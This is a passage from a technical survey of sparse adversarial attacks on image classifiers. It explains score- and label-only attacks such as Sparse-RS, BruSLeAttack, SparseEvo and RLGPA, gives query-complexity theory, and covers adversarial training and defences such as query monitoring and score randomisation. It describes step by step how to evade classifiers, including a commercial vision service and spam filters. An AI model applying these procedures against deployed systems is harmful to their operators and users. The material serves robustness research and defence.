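A low robustness figure is safe to use whatever attack produced it. Scionis and colleagues point out that if a new defence does worse under an attack that uses little computation than an established one does under an attack that uses a lot, more computation can only make the new defence look worse. A high figure should be reported with its date and the name of the attack, because most published figures for sparse robustness predate GRS and many predate sAA. RobustBench, the usual public leaderboard for robust models, covers only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. Scionis and colleagues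 have released a benchmark that includes sparse changes, but it currently contains no gradient-free attacks.

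## Attacks that see only scores or labels

An outside attacker can usually reach a classifier only through queries. An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a change has brought the classifier closer to an error, while one who sees only labels can tell just whether the classifier has made an error. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) argues that success rates are comparable only between attackers with the same access and constraints, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker saw scores or labels and how many queries it was allowed.

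### Why estimated gradients work badly

Attacks of bounded size often estimate the gradient they cannot compute. The attacker nudges the whole input a tiny distance μ in a random direction u and observes the change in the loss L. The average over R directions gives the estimate:

ĝ = (1/R) Σⱼ uⱼ · [L(x + μuⱼ) − L(x)] / μ

Each direction combines the effects of all d coordinates into one number. With R Gaussian directions, the random error in each coordinate of ĝ is about ‖g‖/√R, where ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the true gradient. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 channel values, so a typical entry of the gradient is about 1/388 of ‖g‖. For an entry four times that size, or about 1% of ‖g‖, the error after 10,000 directions is still as large as the entry, and about a third of the other coordinates look at least as important by chance.

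An attack that changes every pixel can tolerate errors in its gradient estimates, because any direction slightly aligned with the true gradient makes some progress. A sparse attack keeps only the coordinates with the largest estimates, and many of those are the ones with the largest errors.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks on two ImageNet networks, with k = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries. PGD0 fooled VGG on 49.1% of the images and ResNet-50 on 38.0%, while a variant of JSMA fooled them on 33.5% and 29.0%, both using estimated gradients. Random search, which estimates no gradient, fooled them on 97.6% and 94.6%. When the attacks had to produce a chosen label, with k = 150, neither gradient-based method succeeded on more than 1.4% of the images, even with 100,000 queries.

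Earlier gradient-free attacks needed many queries. CornerSearch, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), tries all eight extreme colours (each channel at 0 or 1) at every pixel, one pixel at a time, and then combines the most promising changes. The first stage alone takes 401,408 queries on an ImageNet photograph.

The one-pixel attack, also from 2019, made the subject widely known. It evolves a population of candidates, each listing the positions and colours of a few pixels. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) reports that, on a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 1,000 queries, the one-pixel attack's success rate was 19.5% with one pixel, 41.9% with three and 62.3% with five. The paper's own attack reached 27.9%, 69.9% and 86.4% under the same limit.

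### Sparse-RS: random swaps

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that one step of a score-based attack may take several queries. Sparse-RS uses one query per step because it only checks whether one candidate is better than another.

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Query the result and record its loss. This is the margin if any wrong label will do. If the attacker wants a particular label, it is a loss that falls as that label becomes more probable.
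3. Restore some of the k pixels, chosen at random, to their original colours. Replace them with the same number of random pixels from outside the support, again in random extreme colours.
4. Query the new candidate. Keep it if the loss has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

Sparse-RS always changes all k pixels it is allowed and never tries intermediate colours, because larger changes should cause an error sooner. Swapping many pixels at once explores widely early in the search, but later it would break up a nearly successful set of pixels, so the number of swaps falls over time. With k = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack swaps seven or eight pixels at first, three after 200 queries and one after 4,000.

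Most images needed far fewer queries than the limit. At k = 50, the median was 88 for VGG and 150 for ResNet-50, but a minority of hard images raised the means to 737 and 1,176. At k = 150, or 0.3% of the pixels, the attack succeeded on every image, with medians of 25 and 49 queries. Reaching a chosen label was much harder. With k = 150 and a limit of 100,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 98.2% and 95.6% of the images, with medians of 4,914 and 6,960 queries.

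Sparse-RS is the black-box attack in sparse-AutoAttack and is also useful on models whose gradients are impractical to compute. Croce and colleagues tried it on two MNIST classifiers that run a lengthy optimisation for every prediction. With k = 12 and 50,000 queries per image, Sparse-RS produced error rates of 55% and 51%, compared with 29% and 28% for CornerSearch.

### BruSLeAttack: learning which pixels to keep

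Sparse-RS does not use information from failed swaps. If removing a pixel raises the loss, that pixel is probably worth keeping, but the next swap is just as likely to remove it. BruSLeAttack uses the results of past swaps and also simplifies the choice of colours.

Before the search starts, the attack draws a synthetic image in which every channel of every pixel is randomly 0 or 1. A pixel that enters the support takes its colour from this image, so the search only has to find positions. This divides the number of candidates by 8ᵏ, but the attack can't change a pixel's colour if it turns out to be unhelpful.

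For each pixel the attack keeps two counts. The first, n, is the number of rounds in which the pixel was in the support before or after the swap. The second, a, is the number of rounds in which the attack tried to remove it and the loss did not fall. The pixel's weight is a constant plus

(a + 0.01)/(n + 0.01) − 1.

For a pixel with n = 10, this term is about −0.5 if five removals failed and about −1 if none did. For a pixel the attack has never tried, it is 0, which encourages exploration. The paper's formula for a counts additions and its text counts removals, but only removals fit the stated purpose. The attack divides each weight by the sum of all weights to get a probability. These probabilities are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, the usual Bayesian model of unknown probabilities. But a textbook update would add counts of observed draws, so this one is closer to a heuristic score.

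In each round, the attack draws the pixels to keep according to these probabilities. For new pixels, it multiplies the probability by the average difference between the original colour and the synthetic one, because a larger difference changes the image more. It then accepts the candidate only if the loss falls, as Sparse-RS does.

The table gives success rates in percent from the ImageNet tests by Vo and colleagues (2024). ViT is a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of the image to one another from its first layers.

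| Goal | Network | k | Query limit | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 20 | 1,000 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 20 | 5,000 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| Any wrong label | ViT | 20 | 5,000 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 100 | 5,000 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Any wrong label | ViT | 100 | 5,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Chosen label | ResNet-50 | 200 | 4,000 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
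| Chosen label | ResNet-50 | 200 | 10,000 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| Chosen label | ResNet-50 | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
| Chosen label | ViT | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3 | 86.8 |

BruSLeAttack's lead is largest when the attacker needs a chosen label and may change many pixels. On the transformer, the lead almost disappears when any wrong label counts as success. The results at lower query limits may overstate how much better BruSLeAttack is. Sparse-RS scales its schedule of swap sizes to the total query limit, so if the rates at 4,000 queries were recorded partway through a 10,000-query run, Sparse-RS was still making larger swaps than it would have with a limit of 4,000.

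BruSLeAttack's lead must come from the way it picks pixels, not from its synthetic image. When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same fixed colours, its success rate for a chosen label at k = 200 and 10,000 queries rose only from 79.1% to 79.3%.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose a swap lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.6. A score-based attacker keeps the swap and builds on it. A decision-based attacker gets the same correct label before and after, so it cannot tell this swap from one that raised the margin to 4.0.

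Decision-based sparse attacks therefore start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and restore as much of the original image as they can without losing the wrong label. In an untargeted attack, the starting point can be the original image with heavy noise added. In a targeted attack, it is usually a photograph of the target class, which the attacker has to supply. The attacker can count the changed pixels without querying the classifier, and uses queries only to check whether a restoration keeps the wrong label.

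Label-only attacks need a long search that starts with nearly every pixel changed. Vo and colleagues (2024) found that BruSLeAttack with 10,000 score queries succeeded considerably more often on ImageNet than SparseEvo, a leading label-only attack, with 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, it did so with 500 queries to SparseEvo's 2,000. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so these comparisons are only a rough measure of how much seeing the scores helps.

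Label-only attacks designed to make small changes to every pixel do not adapt well to sparse perturbations. In the same study, a sparse version of one such attack, HopSkipJump, still changed 97% of the pixels on average after 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10.

### Pointwise and SparseEvo

Pointwise restores changed coordinates one at a time, querying the classifier after each and keeping the restoration only if the label is still wrong. It can stop with more coordinates changed than necessary, because restoring two together may leave the label wrong even if restoring either one alone corrects it. It is also slow on large images, since a single pass over the pixels of an ImageNet photograph takes 50,176 queries.

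SparseEvo, from Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, can restore hundreds of pixels with one query. It represents a candidate as a mask with 1 for every pixel taken from the starting image and 0 for every original pixel. It first builds a small population of masks by switching off random ones in the initial mask, and keeps only masks that preserve the wrong label. Each round then has four steps:

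1. Pick two masks at random and build a third by copying each entry from one or the other.
2. Combine this with the best mask so far, keeping a 1 only where both have one. If the best mask is 110111 and the new one is 101101, the result is 100101.
3. Switch off a small random fraction of the remaining ones.
4. Query the image. If the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original than the worst member of the population, replace that member.

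"Closer" here means closer in ℓ2 distance, which Vo and colleagues found to work better than ℓ1. The new mask never contains a 1 that the best mask lacks, so the search can only remove changes from its best solution and cannot restore a useful pixel that the best mask has already dropped.

### RLGPA: choosing what to restore next

Restoring large groups of values saves queries at the start, when most changes are unnecessary. Later, such groups almost always contain a value that the attack needs, so restoring them fails. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small neural network that chooses which action to take in each situation.

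1. The network receives a summary of the search, including the share of changes left, the remaining queries and the recent success of each action.
2. It picks one of seven actions. Each combines an order of restoration with a group size of 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of the values that are still changed.
3. The attack divides those values into groups and restores up to 32 groups in turn, with one query each. It keeps the restorations that preserve the wrong label and undoes the others.
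4. The network receives a reward that depends mainly on the share of attempted restorations that succeeded. The attack then regroups the remaining values and starts again.

At the middle setting, the attack restores values in groups of 302 when all 150,528 are changed, and one at a time once 500 or fewer remain changed. Of the three orders of restoration, one starts with the smallest changes and another with the largest. The third uses memory and in effect starts with the values whose restoration has failed the fewest times.

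Zhou and colleagues compared the three attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, giving each attack only the predicted labels and the same query limit. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the median share of the input still changed, both in percent. Success means changing at most 5% of the input on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet.

| Goal | Network | Query limit | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
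|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 500 | 96.0 (0.59) | 86.0 (2.15) | 100.0 (0.26) |
| Any wrong label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 80.0 (0.16) | 87.5 (0.23) | 99.5 (0.04) |
| Chosen label | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.0 (42.24) | 90.0 (2.10) | 24.0 (8.69) |
| Chosen label | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2,000 | 11.0 (22.36) | 95.0 (1.81) | 99.0 (0.85) |
| Chosen label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 0.0 (74.64) | 20.0 (2.75) | 45.5 (1.16) |
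| Chosen label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 0.0 (65.64) | 71.5 (0.70) | 88.5 (0.34) |

RLGPA does best in five of the six rows, but it counts channel values, while the original SparseEvo restores whole pixels. RLGPA's median in the last row is about 512 values. If each were in a different pixel, they would cover 1% of the pixels, more than SparseEvo's 0.70%. RLGPA's lead for a chosen label could therefore shrink or disappear if the budget were counted in pixels. Among the older attacks, Pointwise has a lower median than SparseEvo in the top two rows, whereas in the SparseEvo paper, Vo and colleagues (2022) found SparseEvo ahead on ImageNet at every query limit.

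Learning the step size seems to contribute little. In a separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, Zhou and colleagues found that the full method changed a median of 24.5 values. The median was 25.5 with a fixed relative group size and 26.5 with a random one, and neither difference was significant. Always using the memory order at the middle size also gave 25.5. When the attack never regrouped the remaining values, the median rose to 128.

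The network also needs training. On 20 test images, it left a median of 165 values changed before training and 23 after training on 40 other images. At 2,000 queries per image, that training takes 80,000 queries, so an attacker with only one image to alter would probably do better with the fixed memory rule.

### Patches, frames, lines and segmentation

Some attackers can change only pixels that form a particular shape. Sparse-RS has a version for square patches that alternates between changing the patch's colours and moving it. With a 20 × 20 patch (400 pixels) and 10,000 queries, it fooled VGG on 87.8% of the images and ResNet-50 on 79.5%. Changing only 150 scattered pixels fooled both networks on 100% of the images, so confining the changes to one square makes the attack much weaker. Another version recolours a frame around the edge of the image. The frame's position is fixed, so the attack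 only has to search for colours. A frame two pixels wide covers 1,776 of the image's 50,176 pixels.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin lines on the image, each in a single colour. At each step it tries 25 random lines and adds the best one, until the lines cover a set share of the image. It then tries to replace them one by one with better ones. At a nominal 1% of the area and 5,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 90.0% of the images and a vision transformer on 95.2%, against 82.4% and 80.2% for the patch version of Sparse-RS. The 1% is an average over a batch of images, so the lines may cover more than 1% of some images. When the attack had to make ResNet-50 predict a chosen label, STROKE succeeded less often than IMPACT, an attack that evolves irregular patches (20.2% against 24.6%).

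A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, such as road, car or pedestrian. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) attacks these models using only the map of labels. Its reinforcement learning agent handles the region of each class separately and receives a reward for each additional pixel whose label differs from the model's original prediction. An older reward counted every label change since the previous step, including changes back to the original label.

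The usual measure of segmentation quality divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area, then averages over classes. On street scenes, with just under 1,000 queries, SegPAR reduced DeepLabv3's score from 0.798 to 0.101 by changing 3.3% of the pixels. SparseEvo reduced it to 0.228 by changing 5.4%. SegPAR reduced the score of SETR, a transformer, only from 0.780 to 0.481. These query counts are not comparable with those for classifiers, because each answer contains a label for every pixel.

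### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker can avoid most queries by running a white-box attack on a substitute model and submitting the result to the real one. This has worked poorly so far for sparse attacks. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) used a ResNet-50 as the substitute and attacks that changed about 10% of the pixels. The unprojected version of sPGD succeeded on 99.95% of the images against the substitute, but averaged only 20.3% against five other convolutional networks and 6.9% against five transformers.

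Generators, which are networks trained on many images to produce perturbations, transfer better. Training penalizes a generator for the number of pixels it changes. Song and Jung adjust this penalty after every pass through the training data, raising it when the generator changes too many pixels and lowering it when the generator changes too few. Their best version reached 42.1% on the convolutional networks and 13.5% on the transformers.

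Generators meet their pixel budget only on average. More than 60% of the perturbations from two standard generators changed over 10% of the pixels. When Song and Jung counted those as failures, the two generators had average success rates of 8.0% and 6.4% across all ten networks, below sPGD's 13.6%. Their settings also appear to limit each change to 10/255, so full-range changes might transfer better.

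Croce and colleagues looked for a single 50 × 50 patch that would make VGG assign a chosen label to any image. Patches built using a ResNet succeeded at most 3.3% of the time on VGG, while patches found by random search with 100,000 queries to VGG succeeded about 71% to 73% of the time.

### How close this comes to a deployed service

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker can send thousands of slightly different copies of one image without anyone reacting. Vo and colleagues (2022) note that a service could treat a long run of similar queries as a sign of fraud. Blocking an account after 100 such queries would stop nearly every label-only attack described here. But the block would come too late for at least half of the images in the VGG test of Sparse-RS with k = 50, where the median was 88 queries.

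A service can also make its scores less informative. Random Noise Defense adds noise to each query, so an attacker may accept a swap that hurts the attack or reject one that helps it. Vo and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on ImageNet against BruSLeAttack with k = 100 and 5,000 queries. Of the images originally classified correctly, the undefended network still classified 1.0% correctly under attack, and the defended network 42.6%. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the scores by a random factor, and reports better protection against BruSLeAttack than other randomised defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A positive factor doesn't change the top label, so it doesn't affect label-only attacks.

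The experiments also feed the altered pixels directly to the network. A service that first shrinks a large photograph would blend each changed pixel with its neighbours, which would weaken the change, unless the attacker knew the network's input size and uploaded an image of that size.

Vo and colleagues (2024) came closest to a field test by attacking Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned scores for only some labels, and these scores were not probabilities, so the attack used the difference between the top label's score and the target label's. With about 250 changed pixels and at most 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack obtained the target label for every image tried, while Sparse-RS failed on four. The demonstration used only a handful of images, too few to give a reliable success rate, but it shows that the attack can work with the imperfect scores of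 a real service.

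## How many queries an attacker needs

Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on one ImageNet network, but a better algorithm might need fewer. The query complexity of an attack is the smallest number of queries with which any attacker could reach a given goal. It depends on whether a query returns scores or only a label, and on what the attacker knows at the start.

### Existence, search and whole distributions

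An adversarial example can exist and still take many queries to find. Shamir and colleagues gave a geometric argument that such examples exist, based on the piecewise-linear structure of networks. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) bases its argument on an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a minimum for how much of a space lies close to a given set. In one standard form, if a classifier assigns some label to half of the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, then 99% of the points in the cube are within about 2.1√d coordinate changes of that half. For d = 784, that is 59 pixels. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the cube, so the number for them may be quite different. Even where 59 changes are enough, an attacker still has to find which pixels to change.

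The published query counts for Sparse-RS and its competitors measure how many queries it takes to find an adversarial example for one given input, because these attacks start each image without using anything learned from earlier ones. An attacker with many inputs to alter could instead use queries to learn about the classifier and then apply that knowledge to all of them. Fooling a given share of a whole distribution may therefore take far fewer queries than the number needed per image times the number of images.

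Neither task requires learning the whole classifier, which can take far more queries. Suppose an attacker wants to recover n hidden bits, such as the signs of all the entries of a gradient, and each query returns the number of wrong bits in a guess. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) cites a lower bound of n/log₂(n + 1) queries, because each answer has at most n + 1 possible values and the answers together must distinguish 2ⁿ strings. For the 150,528 channel values of an ImageNet photograph, this is about 8,750 queries, a hundred times the median for Sparse-RS. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) shows that when one class is convex, reconstructing the classifier can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features, but finding nearly the smallest change that evades it does not require that many.

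### Why random swaps work

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains the success of random search with a simple model. An image has d pixels, of which h are helpful to the attacker. Changing a helpful pixel lowers the margin by a fixed amount a, and changing any other pixel does nothing. If S is the support and H the set of helpful pixels, the margin is

m(S) = m₀ − a · |S ∩ H|,

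and the attack succeeds once the support contains r helpful pixels. The paper's example has d = 1,024 (a CIFAR-10 image), k = 20, h = 50 and r = 10.

Suppose an attacker accepts every step, regardless of its effect on the loss, and the attacker's gradients carry no information about H. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten pixels out of twenty, and any particular ten are all helpful with probability at most (50/1,024)¹⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The product, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 70 million, is an upper bound on the chance that a support succeeds. The exact probability, from the hypergeometric distribution, is lower, at about one in 250 million.

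Now let the attacker swap one random pixel at a time and keep the swap only if the margin falls. When the support holds j helpful pixels, a swap improves it only by removing one of the k − j unhelpful pixels and adding one of the h − j helpful ones outside. The probability of this is

pⱼ = (k − j)/k × (h − j)/(d − k).

The average wait for such a swap is 1/pⱼ steps, and the support never loses a helpful pixel. Starting with none, the expected total is therefore

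Σ k(d − k) / [(k − j)(h − j)], for j from 0 to r − 1,

which, with each term rounded to a whole step, is

20 + 22 + 23 + 25 + 27 + 30 + 33 + 36 + 40 + 45 ≈ 300.

A random starting support contains one helpful pixel on average, which saves about 20 steps. Both attackers propose pixels without knowing which will help, but the second is several hundred thousand times faster because it checks the loss and so keeps partial progress.

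Croce and colleagues had earlier proved the same formula for a linear classifier with binary features, in the case where all k chosen coordinates must be among the m most useful (r = k and h = m). This case is slower, and the expected count in the example would rise to about 2,070 if all twenty pixels had to be helpful. The last pixel alone would take 648 steps, because only one pixel in the support would still be worth removing.

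Croce and colleagues compare this search with measuring all d weights, which takes about d queries. Their upper bound on the sum is k(d − k)(ln k + 2)/(m − k), where m is the number of coordinates that are useful enough. With d = 50,176 and k = 50, the bound drops below d once m reaches about 346, or 0.7% of the coordinates. If a fixed share of the coordinates is useful, the number of queries hardly depends on d.

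### How well the model fits

The figure of 300 assumes that the attacker sees scores and that the effects of pixels add up. To check the second assumption, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the effect of a swap with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing the other. The correlation was 0.95 to 1.00 across 17 networks, which supports additivity for single swaps but not over a whole search in which ten or twenty pixels change.

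In the model, each new pixel also gets its best colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours made a pixel helpful and the attacker picked colours at random, the expected number of queries would be eight times as high, about 2,400.

In the example, between 2.2% and 5.0% of random swaps help, depending on how far the search has progressed. For the nine public robust CIFAR-10 networks, the paper uses measured effects of single pixels to estimate that 0.9% to 1.8% of random swaps would lower the margin just before step 1,000. These rates are lower than the example's but not drastically so, especially since the measurements cover only images that had survived that long.

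The measured query counts fit the model less well. For a single image, the model gives a mean of 300 queries with a standard deviation of about 96, so the mean and median are nearly equal. When Sparse-RS attacked VGG with k = 150 and succeeded on every image, the median was 25 queries and the mean was 171. Images must therefore differ greatly in how many helpful pixels they have and how many an attacker needs, so no single choice of h and r describes them all.

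In the model, greedy search also can't get stuck, but real searches apparently do, or at least become very slow. On the robust ImageNet transformer at k = 50, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of the images unbroken, while sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together left 23.4%. So at least 16.9% of the images had an adversarial example that Sparse-RS did not find in 10,000 random swaps.

The evidence better supports the prediction for attackers who accept every step. On the sTRADES network, where the gradient ranks pixels in the wrong order, 10,000 steps of GRS without its acceptance rule lowered accuracy only from about 90% on clean images to 87.2%.

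### When a query returns only a label

Without scores, an attacker cannot distinguish between supports with fewer than ten helpful pixels, so if they submit only permitted inputs, each query again has a one in 250 million chance of succeeding.

But the attacker can submit inputs with more changes than the budget allows. In the model, changing all 1,024 pixels produces the wrong label. The attacker can list the pixels in any order and use binary search, with at most ten queries, to find the shortest initial stretch that gives the wrong label when changed. The last pixel of that stretch must be helpful. The attacker keeps that pixel changed and searches again, and the new shortest stretch ends at another helpful pixel. Ten rounds, or at most 100 queries, reveal ten helpful pixels, so 300 queries is not a lower bound even in this model. Real label-only attacks also start from heavily altered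 inputs, but they need hundreds or thousands of queries, presumably because the effects of a thousand simultaneous changes are far from additive.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved a result of this kind for linear classifiers with binary features, where the attacker wants to change as few features as possible. Their example is a spammer who adds or disguises words until a filter lets a message through. The attacker starts with one legitimate message, which differs from the spam in many words, and undoes each difference in turn if the message still passes without it. The attacker then tries to replace each pair of remaining differences with a single new one, and repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of differences.

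After polynomially many queries, the message contains at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the algorithm would have replaced those two with it. The algorithm reaches this bound without learning the whole filter. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete.

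They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 words to choose from, the attack took a median of 9,000 to 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list. With 23,000 words, the median was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. The median solution had 10% to 17% more changes than the optimum, and none exceeded the optimum by more than 50%. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attack could not start because it found no single word that affected the label.

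Other classifiers allow no such shortcut. Lowd and Meek describe a Boolean classifier that lets through only two inputs, one of which the attacker already has. If the other differs from the attacker's message in five of 784 features, the classifier's labels don't help locate it, and the attacker may have to try all 2.4 × 10¹² combinations of five features. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies a class between these two extremes. No comparable lower bound seems to be known for sparse attacks on ordinary trained neural networks.

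### The entropy bound

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries it takes to attack a whole distribution. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker queries the classifier up to q times, receiving one of two labels each time, and then commits to a rule for perturbing every possible input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best attack with full knowledge of the classifier. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 99% over the choice of training set.

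The lower bound comes from counting. With q one-bit answers, the attacker can end up choosing among at most 2^q rules. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers on which any single rule succeeds. All the rules together then succeed on at most a share 2^q · s. An attacker who may fail with probability κ therefore needs

q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ)/s].

For example, if no rule works on more than one classifier in a million and κ = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe the bound as based on the entropy of the decision boundary, meaning how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who has not seen the training set.

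A clear example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, when the two classes lie on parallel line segments in the plane. Each stretch of its boundary depends only on the nearby training examples, so an attacker who wants to cause nearly all the possible errors needs a number of queries at least proportional to the size of the training set. If the boundary is a straight line instead, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, regardless of the training set's size.

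Another of their theorems shows that an attacker needs at least log₂[η/(3Cδ)] queries, where δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate under the best attack, and C is a constant that measures how evenly the errors are spread. With C = 1 and η = 90%, this minimum is only five queries when the ordinary error rate is 1%, and only 19 when it is one in a million.

These results are stated for two-class problems with separable classes, label-only queries and ℓ2 perturbations. Głuch and Urbanke only remark that other norms are possible. The counting step does not use the norm, so it also holds for rules that change at most k coordinates. The nearest-neighbour example does not carry over, because an attacker who can set one coordinate freely can move a point from one segment to the other. The bound is much weaker when queries return scores. A 32-bit score can take 2³² values instead of two,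 which divides the bound by 32 and reduces the 20 queries above to one.

The same counting gives a lower bound for the additive model. Each support of 20 pixels works for only about one in 250 million choices of the 50 helpful pixels. A label-only attacker therefore needs at least 28 queries to be certain of success, compared with the 100 that binary search may take.

### Perfect adversaries and the cost of learning

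*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers an attacker that receives n inputs and can query the labels of some classifier from a known class. The attacker is a perfect adversary if it returns an adversarial example for every input that has one. It is proper if it queries only permitted perturbations of those inputs, and efficient if the number of queries grows linearly with n. The permitted perturbations can be any set, so the definition covers the ℓ0 ball.

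If the adversary fixes its queries in advance, their labels must be enough to determine which inputs have adversarial examples, whichever classifier from the class is in use. Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of points with this property a witness set. When the classifiers divide the plane with a straight line and the adversary can make ℓ1 changes of size at most 1, the permitted region is a diamond around the input. Any line that cuts off part of the diamond also cuts off a corner, so the input and the four corners form a witness set. For ℓ2 changes, the region is a disc, and no finite set is enough because a line can always cut off a piece that contains none of the queried points.

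Guaranteeing that an attack finds a sparse adversarial change whenever one exists can take a very large number of queries. On binary inputs, a linear classifier can give one label to a single input and the other label to all the rest. To be certain of finding that input whenever it lies in the ℓ0 ball, a proper adversary that sees only labels has to query the entire ball, which has about 2.4 × 10¹² points for d = 784 and k = 5. Lowd and Meek's algorithm avoids this search because it starts with an input from the other class, which here is the input the adversary is looking for.

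Ashtiani and colleagues prove that if an efficient, proper and perfect adversary exists, robust learning does not need many training examples. The proof runs as follows:

1. Run the adversary on the training examples and add all its queries, with their labels, to the training set. This makes the set larger by a constant factor.
2. Consider any classifier that agrees with the true one on the enlarged set. It would have given the adversary the same answers, so it has the same robust errors on the original examples.
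3. Compress the enlarged set to a few points from which a fixed procedure can reconstruct all the labels. Record each queried point as an original example plus the number of the query.
4. A classifier that such a short description determines will also do well on new data, by a standard result of learning theory.

The required number of examples is of order t log² t, with t = V/ε². ε is the acceptable error, and V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors and the procedure in step 3 always returns a member of the class.

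Ashtiani and colleagues also state that if robust learning is hard, then adversarial examples must be hard to find. This offers little reassurance about practical attacks, because it applies only to adversaries that always find an adversarial example when one exists. Sparse-RS misses some and is still dangerous. The link between queries and training examples is also weak, because the number of queries per example enters the proof only through its logarithm. Even a search of 2.4 × 10¹² points adds only about 41 bits to the record of each queried point.

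### Whether a high query cost is security

Głuch and Urbanke see requiring attackers to make many queries as a possible defence for tasks on which no classifier can be fully robust. They suggest that guaranteeing a number of queries exponential in d would arguably solve the problem, but their guarantee so far is much weaker. Their general defence adds randomness to any accurate classifier and forces an attacker to make a number of queries proportional to D/(ε√d), where D is the distance between the classes and ε is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. For d = 784, and ignoring the unknown constant, the guarantee reaches ten queries only if the perturbation is at least 280 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

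A measured query count is even weaker evidence, because it is an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. A defence that multiplies the count for Sparse-RS may work only against Sparse-RS. The theoretical bounds hold only if the classifier stays secret. If the weights are public, or if the attacker knows the training set and the learning algorithm is deterministic, the attacker can copy the classifier and attack the copy without sending any queries.

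Averages can also hide how few queries the most easily attacked images need, and an attacker who can choose the image can pick one of those.

Attacks that need more queries are harder to carry out against a service that keeps its model secret and watches its traffic, because a spammer who has to send 261,000 test messages is easier to notice than one who has to send 100. But the spammer can send them to their own account, and the words that get one message past the filter may work for many other messages.

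## Training classifiers to withstand sparse attacks

Making adversarial examples expensive to find does not remove them. Adversarial training tries to remove them by training the classifier on attacked inputs. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ].

Here xᵢ is one of N training images, and δᵢ may change at most k of its pixels, keeping their values within the legal range. L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In practice, the trainer perturbs a small batch of images to attack the current network, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and moves on to the next batch.

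The inner step needs a fast attack because it runs on every image in every pass through the data. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, report that training a CIFAR-10 network with 20 attack steps per image took over five hours on one GPU. At that speed, training with the 10,000 steps of a proper evaluation would take more than three months. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, found that training on examples from only 20 steps of Sparse-RS, a random search attack, gave trivial robustness.

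The shape of the ℓ0 ball also makes the outer step harder. A slight change in the weights can change which k pixels do the most damage, which makes the training gradient jump. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, call the inner maximisation highly non-smooth.

### sAT and sTRADES

Sparse adversarial training (sAT), which Zhong and colleagues (2024) introduced, uses 20 steps of sPGD as the inner attack and the cross-entropy as the loss. Its variant sTRADES uses the same attack but a different loss:

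cross-entropy on the clean image + 6 × KL(clean prediction, attacked prediction).

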